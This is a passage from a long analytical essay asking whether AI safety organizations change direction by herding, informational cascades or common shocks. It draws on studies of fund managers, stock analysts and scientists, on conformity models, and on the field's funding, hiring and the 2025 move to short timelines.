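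| Informational cascade | 15% | 21% | 27% | 17% |
| Reputational herding | 15% | 21% | 27% | 50% |
| Payoff complementarity | 10% | 14% | 18% | 11% |

The comparisons with outside groups and other funders make both an informational cascade and reputational herding more likely, but leave the odds between them at 1:1. Only the survey answers favour one over the other, raising the odds to 3:1 for reputational herding. If anonymous and signed answers had been similar, a cascade would have been the leading explanation at 32%, with reputational herding at 16%.

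As with pilot results, the multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent, and they would not be if the outside groups and the organizations with other funders were mostly the same people.

The result also depends on the assumed chances. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, recommends first asking what can be concluded from the data under weak assumptions, and reporting a range when the data can't support a single number. If the researcher knows only that anonymous answers would have a 30% to 80% chance of being more doubtful under reputational herding, the final probability of reputational herding is between 33% and 57%.

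Researchers who start with different beliefs can also reach different conclusions from the same observations. Suppose a researcher initially gave a common shock a probability of 80% and each of the other four explanations 5%. After the observations, that researcher would still think a common shock the most likely cause, at 42%, compared with 32% for reputational herding.

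## Evidence from analysts, forecasters and scientists

Financial professionals leave much better records than research organizations do. A stock analyst publishes a dated forecast of a company's earnings, the company announces the actual figure within months, and anyone can check a year later whether the analyst still has the job. Economists have therefore tested reputational herding mainly on analysts, fund managers and economic forecasters. They can see whether employers punish people for standing out, and whether those with the most to fear from punishment stand out less, though they usually can't see what private evidence these people had.

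### Who loses their job for being different

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 sole managers of US stock funds who were in charge at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted managers as terminated if they lost their fund and then either left fund management or ended up at a smaller fund. The termination rate was 15.5% a year.

They measured boldness by comparing how each fund split its money across ten industries with the average split among similar funds. They made the same comparison for *unsystematic risk*, the ups and downs in a fund's returns that the market as a whole doesn't explain. They checked whether bolder managers lost their jobs more often than others with the same performance. The table shows how many percentage points one standard deviation of extra boldness added to the yearly chance of termination.

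| Manager's age and kind of boldness | Trailed the market | Beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| 35, unusual mix of industries | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| 35, unusual level of risk | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| 45, unusual mix of industries | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| 45, unusual level of risk | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Only the effects of 4.5, 5.5 and 2.7 points are statistically significant. A third kind of boldness, large bets on the direction of the whole market, gave weaker results.

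Younger managers also behaved more conventionally. A manager ten years younger than average deviated about 11% less from the typical mix of industries and 12% less from the typical level of risk. Firing can't easily explain this difference, because firing bold young managers should leave a more cautious group of older ones.

Employers fire younger managers for deviating from the average even when their returns are no worse. These firings are better evidence of reputational herding than the managers' tendency to stay near the average. Younger managers may stay there because they know less, as the cascade model would also predict, but knowing less wouldn't explain the firings.

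Another possible reason for the penalty is that a company selling a growth fund has promised its customers a certain style of investing, and may enforce that promise whatever it thinks of the manager's ability. Chevalier and Ellison give the example of Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. The press criticised him for concentrating the fund in technology stocks in 1995, even though it beat 80% of growth funds that year, and then for moving into cash and bonds. He left Fidelity after this criticism. Likewise, a funder may object when a grantee spends the money on a different project, however talented the grantee is. The data also cover too few years to separate the effect of being young from the effect of belonging to a particular generation.

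Stock analysts face similar penalties. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. At equal accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's model well, because in that model disagreeing with others suggests low ability, regardless of who turns out to be right.

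In an earlier version of the paper, Hong and colleagues (1998) reported that older analysts deviate more from the consensus and tend to publish before younger ones. The order of publication is harder to interpret, because the people with the best evidence also act first in Zhang's model of waiting, where nobody cares about reputation.

Employers sometimes reward things other than ability. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make a favourable job move. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had underwritten, their job moves depended more on optimism and less on accuracy. People whose evaluators prefer the same answer could converge on it without copying each other or worrying about looking incompetent. This is similar to the influence a shared funder has on grantees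 through money.

### Caution doesn't always come with youth

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found the same age pattern among economists who forecast American output for *Business Week*. As they became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. If older forecasters had deviated because they knew more, their accuracy should not have fallen. The result therefore looks like anti-herding by established forecasters, and it is compatible with younger ones forecasting honestly.

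*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, repeated Lamont's test of the *Business Week* survey on the bank's own survey and got contradictory results. A difference in how the two surveys work could explain both results, according to the paper.

Anonymity is a likely explanation for the difference between the two surveys, since the Philadelphia survey identifies forecasters only by a code, while *Business Week* prints their names. If this is the reason, the surveys provide a real-world comparison of signed and anonymous answers, and the result favours reputational herding over an informational cascade.

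Chevalier and Ellison found that inexperienced fund managers take less risk than experienced ones, but Chung's doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays in Financial Economics* (2017), found that this no longer held after 2000. In that later period, companies paid more attention to recent performance when deciding whom to fire, and this change mostly affected experienced managers. Funds' returns also deviated about 30% less from a standard benchmark model than they had before 2000.

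Chung's finding is evidence about career concerns because behaviour changed when the risk of being fired changed. It suggests that caution depends more on exposure to an evaluator's judgement than on age. But Chung measured risk, and people can avoid risk without copying anyone. Chevalier and Ellison note that a fund manager who wants less unsystematic risk has a reason to hold something close to the whole market, even if that means moving away from other managers' holdings.

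Other studies also conflict on the effect of experience. Chung lists five in which less experienced professionals take more risk and three in which more experienced ones do. One of the five, *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (Graham, 1999), tested whether newsletters followed the recommendations of Value Line, a prominent investment adviser. Newsletter analysts were more likely to follow if they had a high reputation or low ability. Graham's model also predicts more herding when analysts' private signals are correlated, or when strong public information contradicts an analyst's own evidence.

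The predictions about low ability and strong public information would also hold in a cascade. The effect of a high reputation better distinguishes reputational herding from a cascade, because people with a good reputation have something to lose, which is a reason to copy others only in reputational herding.

Jaffe and Mahoney (1999), in *The Performance of Investment Newsletters*, found little if any sign that newsletters' recommendations depended on one another. This doesn't directly contradict Graham, who studied which newsletters follow one particular leader. Jaffe and Mahoney also found that newsletters tend to recommend securities that have recently done well. Newsletters that pick the same recent winners will make similar recommendations even if their writers don't read one another.

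### Analysts who exaggerate

None of these comparisons between young and old shows what an honest forecast would have been. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who Herds?*, found a way to test whether forecasts are honest without seeing analysts' private evidence.

Suppose the consensus forecast of a company's earnings is $1.00 a share. An analyst's own evidence points to $1.10, and the true figure is equally likely to be above or below that. If the analyst publishes $1.10, the forecast will be too high half the time. An analyst who herds and publishes $1.05 will be too high less often, and one who exaggerates and publishes $1.15 will be too high more often (31% and 69% of the time, if errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cents). Over many forecasts, a researcher can tell these analysts apart by how often they overshoot the true figure in the direction they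 moved from the consensus.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd on average, placing their forecasts too far from the consensus. The test allows for shared information and industry-wide surprises, both of which can make honest forecasts look copied.

Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, similarly found that analysts on average gave their private information more weight than it deserved, especially when their forecast was more favourable than the consensus. Analysts may do this because they sincerely overrate their evidence, but such overconfidence doesn't explain why they exaggerate good news more than bad. That difference looks more like a response to the reward for optimism that Hong and Kubik found.

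These findings and the earlier ones about young analysts can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose that in the example above an inexperienced analyst publishes $1.12, and an experienced one with the same evidence publishes $1.16. The inexperienced analyst is closer to the consensus, as Hong and colleagues found, but both are exaggerating, as Bernhardt and colleagues found. In this case the penalty for boldness has made the inexperienced analyst more honest. Evidence that junior people deviate less therefore does not by itself show that they are suppressing what they know.

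Incentives also change within a career, and even within a year. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang used data from 1991 to 2007 and treated analysts as competing both for a place among the industry's "all-stars" and against colleagues at their own firm. Analysts who were behind partway through the contest were more likely than those ahead to make bolder forecasts afterward, and the effect was stronger among the inexperienced. Inexperienced analysts may thus stay close to the consensus when their position is secure but depart from it when they are losing.

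An employer that wants publicity may value a striking forecast that turns out right more than a series of unremarkable ones. If analysts learn how able they are over their careers, Avery and Chevalier's model predicts that they will herd early and anti-herd later. Whether experts who care about their reputations herd or anti-herd therefore depends on what the evaluator rewards and how much the expert has to lose.

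### What scientific papers reveal

Scientists publish no consensus forecast that a researcher could compare with the truth, so studies of conformity in science rely mostly on publication records.

Rzhetsky and colleagues (2006), in *Microparadigms*, used software to collect a very large number of published statements about interactions between molecules. They put agreeing and conflicting statements about the same interaction in order and estimated how much each one influenced those that followed. Published statements, whether true or not, affected how later researchers interpreted their own experiments. They concluded that anyone who builds on this literature may have to treat it as chains of dependent claims rather than independent observations.

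They could not tell from the data how much harm this had done. Their findings were consistent with under 5% of published results being false, or over 90%, but hardly anything in between. This is because if each paper relies heavily on the ones before it, the papers will agree whether the first was right or wrong.

This comes closest to an informational cascade of all the field evidence here, because researchers appear to let earlier claims outweigh their own data. But publication records can't confirm that they do, since a biologist who got a contrary result may have believed it and still left it out for fear of what a referee would think.

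Scientists also have reasons other than copying to choose conventional topics. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed millions of biomedical abstracts as a network of chemicals and the relationships between them. Papers that added something new to the network, rather than going deeper into what was already there, were rare. They were more likely to have a high impact, but the extra reward didn't make up for the greater risk of publishing nothing.

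In an invented example, an innovative paper earns 50% more citations than a conventional one, but an innovative project is half as likely to produce a paper, so it earns 25% fewer citations on average. A scientist who chooses the conventional topic for this reason resembles Holmström's cautious manager. The study's weak point is that its authors had to infer how risky innovation is, because failed projects leave no abstract.

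*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with similar fields whose stars survived, to isolate the effect of a star's death. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published less in these fields, while scientists who had never worked with the stars published about 8% more on average. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

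A star scientist's death is not evidence about whether their ideas were right, so an informational cascade does not explain why outsiders enter the field afterwards, unless they had been copying the star's continuing choices. Reluctance to challenge a leading figure explains their entry better. That reluctance could be reputational herding, if outsiders feared the judgement of the star and the star's allies. But outsiders may also have stayed away because the star was hard to compete with, which is not conformity. The study gives strong evidence that prominent people can keep others out of a field, but much weaker evidence about how they do so.

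### Conformity as a taste

People may also just like agreeing with those around them. In *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets* (2008), Hirshleifer and Teoh list this preference as a source of herding, separate from learning by observation and from sanctions against people who deviate. Their example is a teenager who wants an iPhone mainly because others talk about it.

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, model scientists who have this taste. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods, A and B, and B succeeds slightly more often. Scientists test whichever method they are using, see the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs correctly. But they also gain a small amount, *k*, for every connected colleague who used the same method in the last round, and lose *k* for every one who used the other. If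 *a* colleagues used A and *b* used B, the value of using A is

*k*(*a* − *b*) + the estimated success rate of A

and the value of B has the same form with *a* and *b* swapped.

Suppose a single link joins two groups of six scientists, and everyone is connected to everyone else in their own group. One group uses A and the other uses B. The scientist in the A group who has the outside link sees the results from B and correctly estimates that B succeeds 60% of the time and A 50%. If *k* is 0.02, A is worth 0.50 + 0.02 × (5 − 1) = 0.58 to this scientist and B is worth 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52, so the scientist keeps using A. The rest of the group therefore never sees a result from B and has no reason to switch.

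Weatherall and O'Connor find that two groups can be permanently polarized in both belief and behaviour. The results depend on who is connected to whom, but a desire to conform generally makes a community worse at reaching an accurate consensus.

Publishing results isn't a reliable remedy. If the B group sent its data to everyone in the example, all six scientists in the A group would learn that B is better. Each of the five without an outside link would still value A at 0.60 and B at 0.50, so nobody would switch. Publishing results would break a cascade much more easily. Anonymity wouldn't help the A group either, since its scientists aren't afraid of being judged. Asking them what they believe would identify them, because they would readily say that B is better.

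Earlier models were more favourable to conformity, or at least to its long-run effects. Weatherall and O'Connor describe one by Zollman (2010) in which each person starts with one private piece of evidence and then adopts whatever most of their contacts believe. This often improves accuracy, because the majority opinion combines many independent signals. In a model by Mohseni and Williams (2017), people share opinions instead of data and account for the possibility that others are only conforming. Such a community always reaches the truth eventually. In the short run it does better when people have few connections, because they are more likely to say what they think. Opinions are especially uninformative when everyone is connected to one central person.

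All of this is theory, and the historical cases that Weatherall and O'Connor cite as motivation are ambiguous. In the 1720s, the physician Charles Maitland knew that variolation (deliberate infection with a mild case of smallpox) protected people, but he hesitated to perform it in front of other British doctors. He may have wanted to conform to his colleagues' practice, or he may have feared for his reputation, as his hesitation in front of an audience suggests. Weatherall and O'Connor say that we can't know whether conformity caused the resistance to variolation.

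### AI tools and narrower research

AI tools could narrow research even if scientists never look at what their colleagues are doing. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed tens of millions of papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but AI adoption was associated with a drop of about 5% in the range of topics studied, as work moved towards areas with plenty of data.

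This looks more like a common shock than herding. If a new tool makes some topics easier to study, many people will choose those topics for the same good reason. Copying may add to the effect, because papers on data-rich topics get noticed, but the study wasn't designed to separate the two effects. It also can't fully rule out that scientists already working on popular topics were quicker to adopt AI. It counts older kinds of machine learning as AI, so it provides little evidence about chatbots specifically.

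People can also form the same opinions because they use the same tools. In Chupilkin's experiment with AI readers, all 1,000 agents chose the same paper, including the 500 that had no information about the others' choices. Research groups that ask the same model which directions look promising might likewise agree without consulting each other, and their agreement would reflect little more than that model's output. Chupilkin mentions a 2026 preprint by Tang and Yang on concentration in the ideas that AI research agents generate, so the problem may affect what researchers choose to study as well as what they read.

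### How much carries over to AI safety

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that evaluators sometimes judge people on how conventional they are. Fund companies did this even though they could see every manager's returns. A funder of AI safety research has far less evidence to judge applicants by, so it probably pays at least as much attention to how conventional their plans look. Studies of mutual funds can't establish how much weight any particular funder gives this.

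Age is a poor guide to who will conform, because the age patterns differ between surveys of economists and changed among fund managers within about a decade. Chung's finding that behaviour shifts with the risk of dismissal is a better starting point. In AI safety, the senior director of a nonprofit that must renew its only large grant next year may have more reason to conform than a junior researcher who could easily get a job at an AI company.

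Anti-herding could also carry over to AI safety. A new researcher with no reputation to protect, like an analyst who is losing a tournament, has little to lose by departing from the consensus, and a striking forecast of doom or of safety attracts more readers than a moderate one. A field can reward both conformity in grant decisions and exaggeration in public debates, so public disagreement is weak evidence that organizations choose their programmes independently.

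The star effect is more worrying in a field as small as AI safety, where a single prominent researcher could discourage a large share of the people able to test an alternative. Azoulay and colleagues could average over hundreds of deaths, mostly in fields with many outsiders ready to move in. AI safety would have too few such cases for anyone to measure the effect.

Bernhardt and colleagues' test is the easiest to reuse. Many people in AI safety publish numerical forecasts, and some resolve within a year, such as predictions of AI systems' scores on a particular benchmark. A researcher could check whether forecasters who depart from the visible consensus tend to overshoot the actual result or fall short of it. The main difficulty is that one unexpectedly capable AI system can make nearly everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction, so fifty forecasts of one score may provide little more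 evidence than a single observation. The test would therefore need many questions over several years. Even then, it would cover only forecasts, since a choice of research programme has no date when the right answer becomes known.

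## Deference, funding and hiring in AI safety

An informational cascade requires organizations that can see one another's choices but not all the evidence behind them. Reputational herding requires someone whose opinion of an organization's ability decides whether it gets money or staff. Both conditions hold in AI safety to some extent, but most of the evidence for this is testimony from people inside the field, many of whom have a stake in the answer.

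### Who sees what

AI safety organizations have little trouble watching one another. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, funders and researchers work in the same few buildings in a handful of cities, and some live with and date only each other. Many post their findings first on LessWrong, a community forum, instead of sending them to a journal. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

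People who meet this often can also tell each other their reasons, which makes a cascade less likely. More of the evidence stays hidden at AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely review papers before publication, and that most of their comments are about how the work will look. Nonprofits can be secretive too. Ajeya Cotra, one of 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), thought that groups like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest, had kept too many results to themselves. When a secretive organization changes course, outsiders have to guess why, as they do in the basic cascade model.

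Co-authorship data are less useful here than they look. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as bias in systems already in use. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one field, far more than when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

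The 83% figure overstates how separate the two fields are. It is higher than the figures for safety alone (73.5%) and ethics alone (68.2%), and the three are exactly consistent if the calculation leaves out everyone who worked on both. There would then be about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every tie between the fields, and 4.9 out of 5.9 is 83%. Roytburg and Miller count 51% of these authors as having worked on both, although one keyword from each list was enough to put someone in that group.

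Co-authors also see each other's evidence, so people in a dense co-authorship network pool what they know. Citations would better show who follows whom, but Roytburg and Miller avoided them as a noisy measure of influence. They also left out preprints, where a lot of safety research appears.

Their results do suggest that outside criticism reaches safety researchers through very few people. Leclerc reports in *Closing the Gap*, using the same study, that 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields run through 1% of authors. A field that gets few outside views has fewer independent signals than its number of papers suggests. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who have a similar worry about claims that AI systems scheme against their users. They point out that a small set of overlapping authors, who already expected very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the papers. A reader who counted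 each paper as a separate signal would make the double-counting mistake that Eyster and Rabin model.

### The argument over deference

Members of the AI safety community have complained about deference for years. Much of the argument took place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers and took up AI risk early. In an online discussion around 2020, one researcher recalled that a few years earlier many people had expected AGI to arrive soon and suddenly, and that views had since become more moderate. The researcher doubted that new evidence could explain the whole shift, because many of the arguments that changed people's minds could have appeared a decade earlier, and some had. The researcher thought too much deference was probably part of the explanation.

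The researcher also credited a colleague with the point that people often misread the leaders they follow. Prominent members were less certain and more optimistic than others believed. This would make copying less useful than in an ordinary cascade, where followers know what their predecessors chose. Even occasional misreadings can make copying worse than relying on one's own evidence.

Another participant remembered people in 2016 and 2017 similarly poring over brief remarks they had heard third-hand. At one point, many were discussing the news that people at OpenAI had short timelines, without knowing which people or how short the timelines were.

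But the same participant hardly recognized the claimed shift in views. They said most of the people they knew had kept roughly the same opinions, while younger researchers with other opinions had joined. If so, the shift didn't require anyone to copy anyone else. The average view in a growing field can change a lot even if no individual changes their mind, and an organization can change direction the same way by hiring. Staff turnover is therefore another ordinary explanation for a pivot. It can be tested by asking people who were there before and after, who should report little change in their own views.

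In McLean's interviews, four of the 17 experts similarly complained of too little independent thought. Alex Turner objected to "hero worship" of a few thinkers. Ole Jorgensen suspected there were "probably lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". If Jorgensen is right, surveys that ask people whether they defer will undercount deference.

Someone new to the field is often right to defer to a more experienced researcher, and will reach correct conclusions more often that way than by trusting a weak hunch. In a cascade, people set aside useful evidence of their own, and none of these complaints includes an example of that. The complaints make it plausible that the field has the habits a cascade depends on, but they don't show that one happened.

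### One large funder, several judges

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder, but its share is falling. The table shows estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
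| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** |

These numbers are rough. Many are guesses, some money is counted twice because one funder passed it to another, and the table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The bulletin's figures also change with regular updates. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2025 total at $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which would make its share 69%.

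Figures for earlier years are less reliable. Leclerc repeats an estimate that Coefficient Giving supplied about 60% of a 2024 total of $110–130 million, but Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million that year, which is more than the estimated total from all funders.

A funder's share of the money also doesn't show how many people are judging who should get it. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Twelve part-time recommenders advise on that round, so his money reaches organizations through a second set of judges. Coefficient Giving took its new name partly to reflect its growing number of donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). But when a new donor gives through Coefficient Giving, the money has more sources while the same staff still decide who deserves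 it.

If organizations are following funding, more donors with different priorities would help. If they are protecting their reputations, the field needs more judges who disagree with one another. It already has some at Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give about $45 million in its first round. The fund's fifteen evaluators include Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagree about whether the field has a consensus on pausing AI.

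A single application may still depend on very few people. Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. The change was meant to speed up decisions and probably does, but it also means one grantmaker's opinion of an organization can matter a great deal.

### What funders reward

Funders judge applicants' ability, as the reputational model requires. In a 2025 letter turning down a Washington advocacy group, Open Philanthropy praised the group's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills and found its lobbying record too weak. Open Philanthropy's published criteria for AI governance grants include an applicant's track record and strategic judgment.

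The group later shut down, and its director published a long complaint about how the main funders make decisions. The director said that none of them had given the group scores or explained how they weighed different factors. The director also reviewed the backgrounds of grantmakers at five funders and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 experts in political advocacy, giving part credit for partial experience. In the director's view, grantmakers favour research because they come from research and find it easier to appreciate.

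The director had lost an organization because of these decisions and was not a neutral observer. One fund manager replied that he or she doubted any well-functioning fund has formal criteria, and said that the fund deliberately uses people with different principles. Another grantmaker worried that groups would game explicit targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Both replies are reasonable, and following a fashion is less likely to win a grant from a fund whose managers disagree.

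Vague standards could still encourage herding, because applicants who don't know what a funder wants can imitate the groups that got money. Lewars heard organizations ask what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. That is consistent with herding, but any sensible applicant might ask the same thing. Neither the director nor Lewars reports a case where a group joined a programme to look competent despite having evidence against it.

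Funding can align organizations without informational cascades or reputational herding. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of its money, was not well placed to support some areas and organizations. A group working in one of those areas has to find another donor or change its plans, even if the funder thinks it is capable. Funding can also align the field through selection. If only the organizations that already agree with a funder grow, the field will come to share the funder's views even if every leader is sincere.

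A funder's encouragement can also lead many groups to make the same move at once. Coefficient Giving has urged its strongest grantees to propose bigger budgets, and several have. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If many grantees expand in the same year, this encouragement is enough to explain it. Grants of that length should, if anything, weaken the reputational motive, because the recipients don't have to win approval again the following year.

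Grantees may also influence their funders. Coefficient Giving's first reason for moving faster is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. It funds some of the research these experts rely on, including Epoch AI's, so the funder and its grantees may each be treating the other's opinion as confirmation. The head of its AI safety grantmaking also cites direct evidence, such as their own daily use of AI and revenue growth at AI companies, and says that most of its AI teams hedge across different timelines, so expecting AGI later does not necessarily put a grantee out of favour. This does not establish how much evidence lay behind the field's move to shorter timelines, including the decision by 80,000 Hours.

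### Getting in, and getting hired

Training programmes and employers judge people at the start of their careers more often than funders do. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer says MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, but gives no exact acceptance rate.

Strong competition could make applicants more cautious or more bold. Someone who expects to be near the cutoff might propose a safe project on a popular topic. But the stock analysts who were losing a tournament became bolder, and an applicant with little chance of a place on ordinary merits may do the same. Which happens depends on what the selectors reward. Researchers could learn that from accepted and rejected proposals, if a programme released them, but not from an admission rate.

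Personal connections make conformity more likely. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has also hired from Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. When people hire through acquaintances, a reputation for bad judgment may follow someone from one employer to the next. But connections may also reduce the pressure to conform, because a candidate with an unusual view may have more chance to explain it to a friend than to a stranger reading a form.

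AI companies also influence what researchers choose to study. The former OpenAI employee said that staff avoid projects if they don't expect permission to publish the results. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Such an approval process would reward researchers for reaching a preferred conclusion, as brokerage firms did when they favoured optimistic analysts. Both accounts are anonymous and describe one company, though, and Jacob Hilton, who worked there until 2023, said he had been relatively free to do research with no commercial use.

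### Agreement in public, disagreement in interviews

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht argues that when some AI safety policy groups adopt a proposal, most of the others often follow, with little public disagreement. He attributes this to the field's origins. A few funders with the same idea of a good organization chose which groups to start, those groups recruited through the same few channels, and the leaders of what he calls a highly deferent movement decided which ideas to pursue.

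Leicht thinks this was reasonable at the time, because few people took AI seriously and copying a kind of organization that worked was efficient. He objects that the field kept doing it after conditions changed. He also concedes that there may be more variety than outsiders can see.

His argument contains another reason to conform, unrelated to ability. Politicians treat safety groups as a single bloc, so one group's failure hurts the rest. His example is SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most capable AI systems. Some groups campaigned hard for it, and most safety organizations suffered when this backfired. Groups that share the damage have good reason to discourage each other from taking risks. This is closer to payoff complementarity than to herding, and it would persist even if every funder judged perfectly.

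McLean's interviews suggest that Leicht is right about the hidden variety. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean asked the 17 experts how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what mistakes the field had made. There was more disagreement than McLean expected, or than an outsider might infer:

- Seven thought the first human-level AI would be much like existing language models, and four thought it would be quite different.
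- Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.
- Eight called the field too insular.
- Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all of which people worried about AI safety helped to found, was probably a bad thing.

These counts are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone.

The sample exaggerates disagreement because McLean looked for people with different opinions, but it also leaves some disagreement out, because several interviewees criticized MIRI and nobody from MIRI was available. McLean also asked people for their own view of the world, without deferring to others. That is the right question for finding private signals, but people may not act on their answers. An expert whose own evidence suggests that a programme is misguided can reasonably join it after learning that most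 respected colleagues think otherwise.

Most of the quotations are attributed by name, which is mild evidence that the interviewees did not strongly fear speaking out. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that published the interviews, said that the AI safety community had quite possibly been harmful for the world. But McLean chose interviewees partly for their seniority, and senior people have less to lose. A junior researcher who needs a grant next year might have been more careful.

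A newer survey covers more people. In February 2026, the organizers of an invitation-only summit for leaders in existential risk surveyed attendees and published anonymous answers from the 59 who consented. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Their views on timing were closer together, with half naming a year between 2031 and 2036 as the one by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. AGI was defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

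Of the 59 respondents, 43 also wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power permanently, although their estimates of the overall risk were far apart. This is the pattern of varied beliefs and similar choices that Leicht and McLean together describe. It need not mean that anyone copied, because the survey asked about changes to current spending, and people with very different fears can agree that the field has neglected something.

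One critic thought the survey results partly reflected the organizers' own views, because they had invited people with similar outlooks and given them a reading list in which prominent members of the community argued for more work on this same danger. An organizer replied that attendees had upvoted those essays themselves, and that many had probably answered before reading them. On another question, those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more work on AI systems that might seize control themselves, while those who expected it later tended to want less. People who only repeated the prevailing opinion would be unlikely to differ in this way.

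These anonymous answers aren't a test of reputational herding, because the organizers didn't compare them with signed ones. The attendees who refused to let the organizers publish their answers could also be the ones whose private views differ most from their public ones.

The clearest reports of a gap between private and public views concern what leaders tell the public rather than what they tell funders. In another online discussion, one member of the community said that leaders of AI safety groups play down their worries about extinction in public to win allies, but thought that they and their largest funder privately agreed on the goal. Another participant suspected that groups pick leaders who suit the funding available, and that people come to believe what it is convenient to believe. If both are right, leaders are hiding their views from the public but not from their funder, and a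 survey that compared signed and anonymous answers could find a large gap even without reputational herding. The survey would have to ask separately what each leader tells the public and what they tell the funder.

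## The 2025 turn to short timelines

80,000 Hours announced on 20 March 2025 that it would focus on AGI. Soon afterwards, in *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a newcomer to effective altruism listed several other organizations that had suddenly changed direction and asked what protects the community from such upheaval. The list gives no dates, and some of the changes, such as ending support for under-18s, may have been unrelated to timelines.

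At least three organizations said publicly that they had changed their plans because of how fast AI was advancing: 80,000 Hours, ARIA and BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses. The table lists their announcements alongside the evidence and forecasts of the time.

| Date | Evidence or forecast | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, the first reasoning model | |
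| December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3, a much stronger one | |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, which reproduces o1's approach at much lower cost | |
| 19 March 2025 | METR publishes measurements of how long a task AI can complete | |
| 20 March 2025 | | 80,000 Hours narrows its focus to AGI |
| 3 April 2025 | *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, appears | |
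| 2025 (undated) | | BlueDot redesigns its courses |
| 28 November 2025 | | ARIA explains its pivot |
| December 2025 | The *AI 2027* forecasters move their dates one to two years later | |
| January 2026 | Metaculus, a forecasting site, puts AGI in November 2033, compared with July 2031 a year earlier | |
| After January 2026 | | 80,000 Hours replaces "by 2030" with "within the next decade" |
| April 2026 | The *AI 2027* forecasters shorten their timelines again | |

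Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which made them much better at mathematics and coding. METR measured progress by how long tasks take a skilled person, and found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months.

*AI 2027* came out two weeks after 80,000 Hours announced its decision, and METR published its measurements only a day before the announcement, so neither prompted the decision unless staff saw the work early. The new reasoning models may have settled the discussion within 80,000 Hours, but they can't have started it. A staff member wrote under the announcement that the organization had been discussing the change for more than a year, which dates the discussion to before o1's release.

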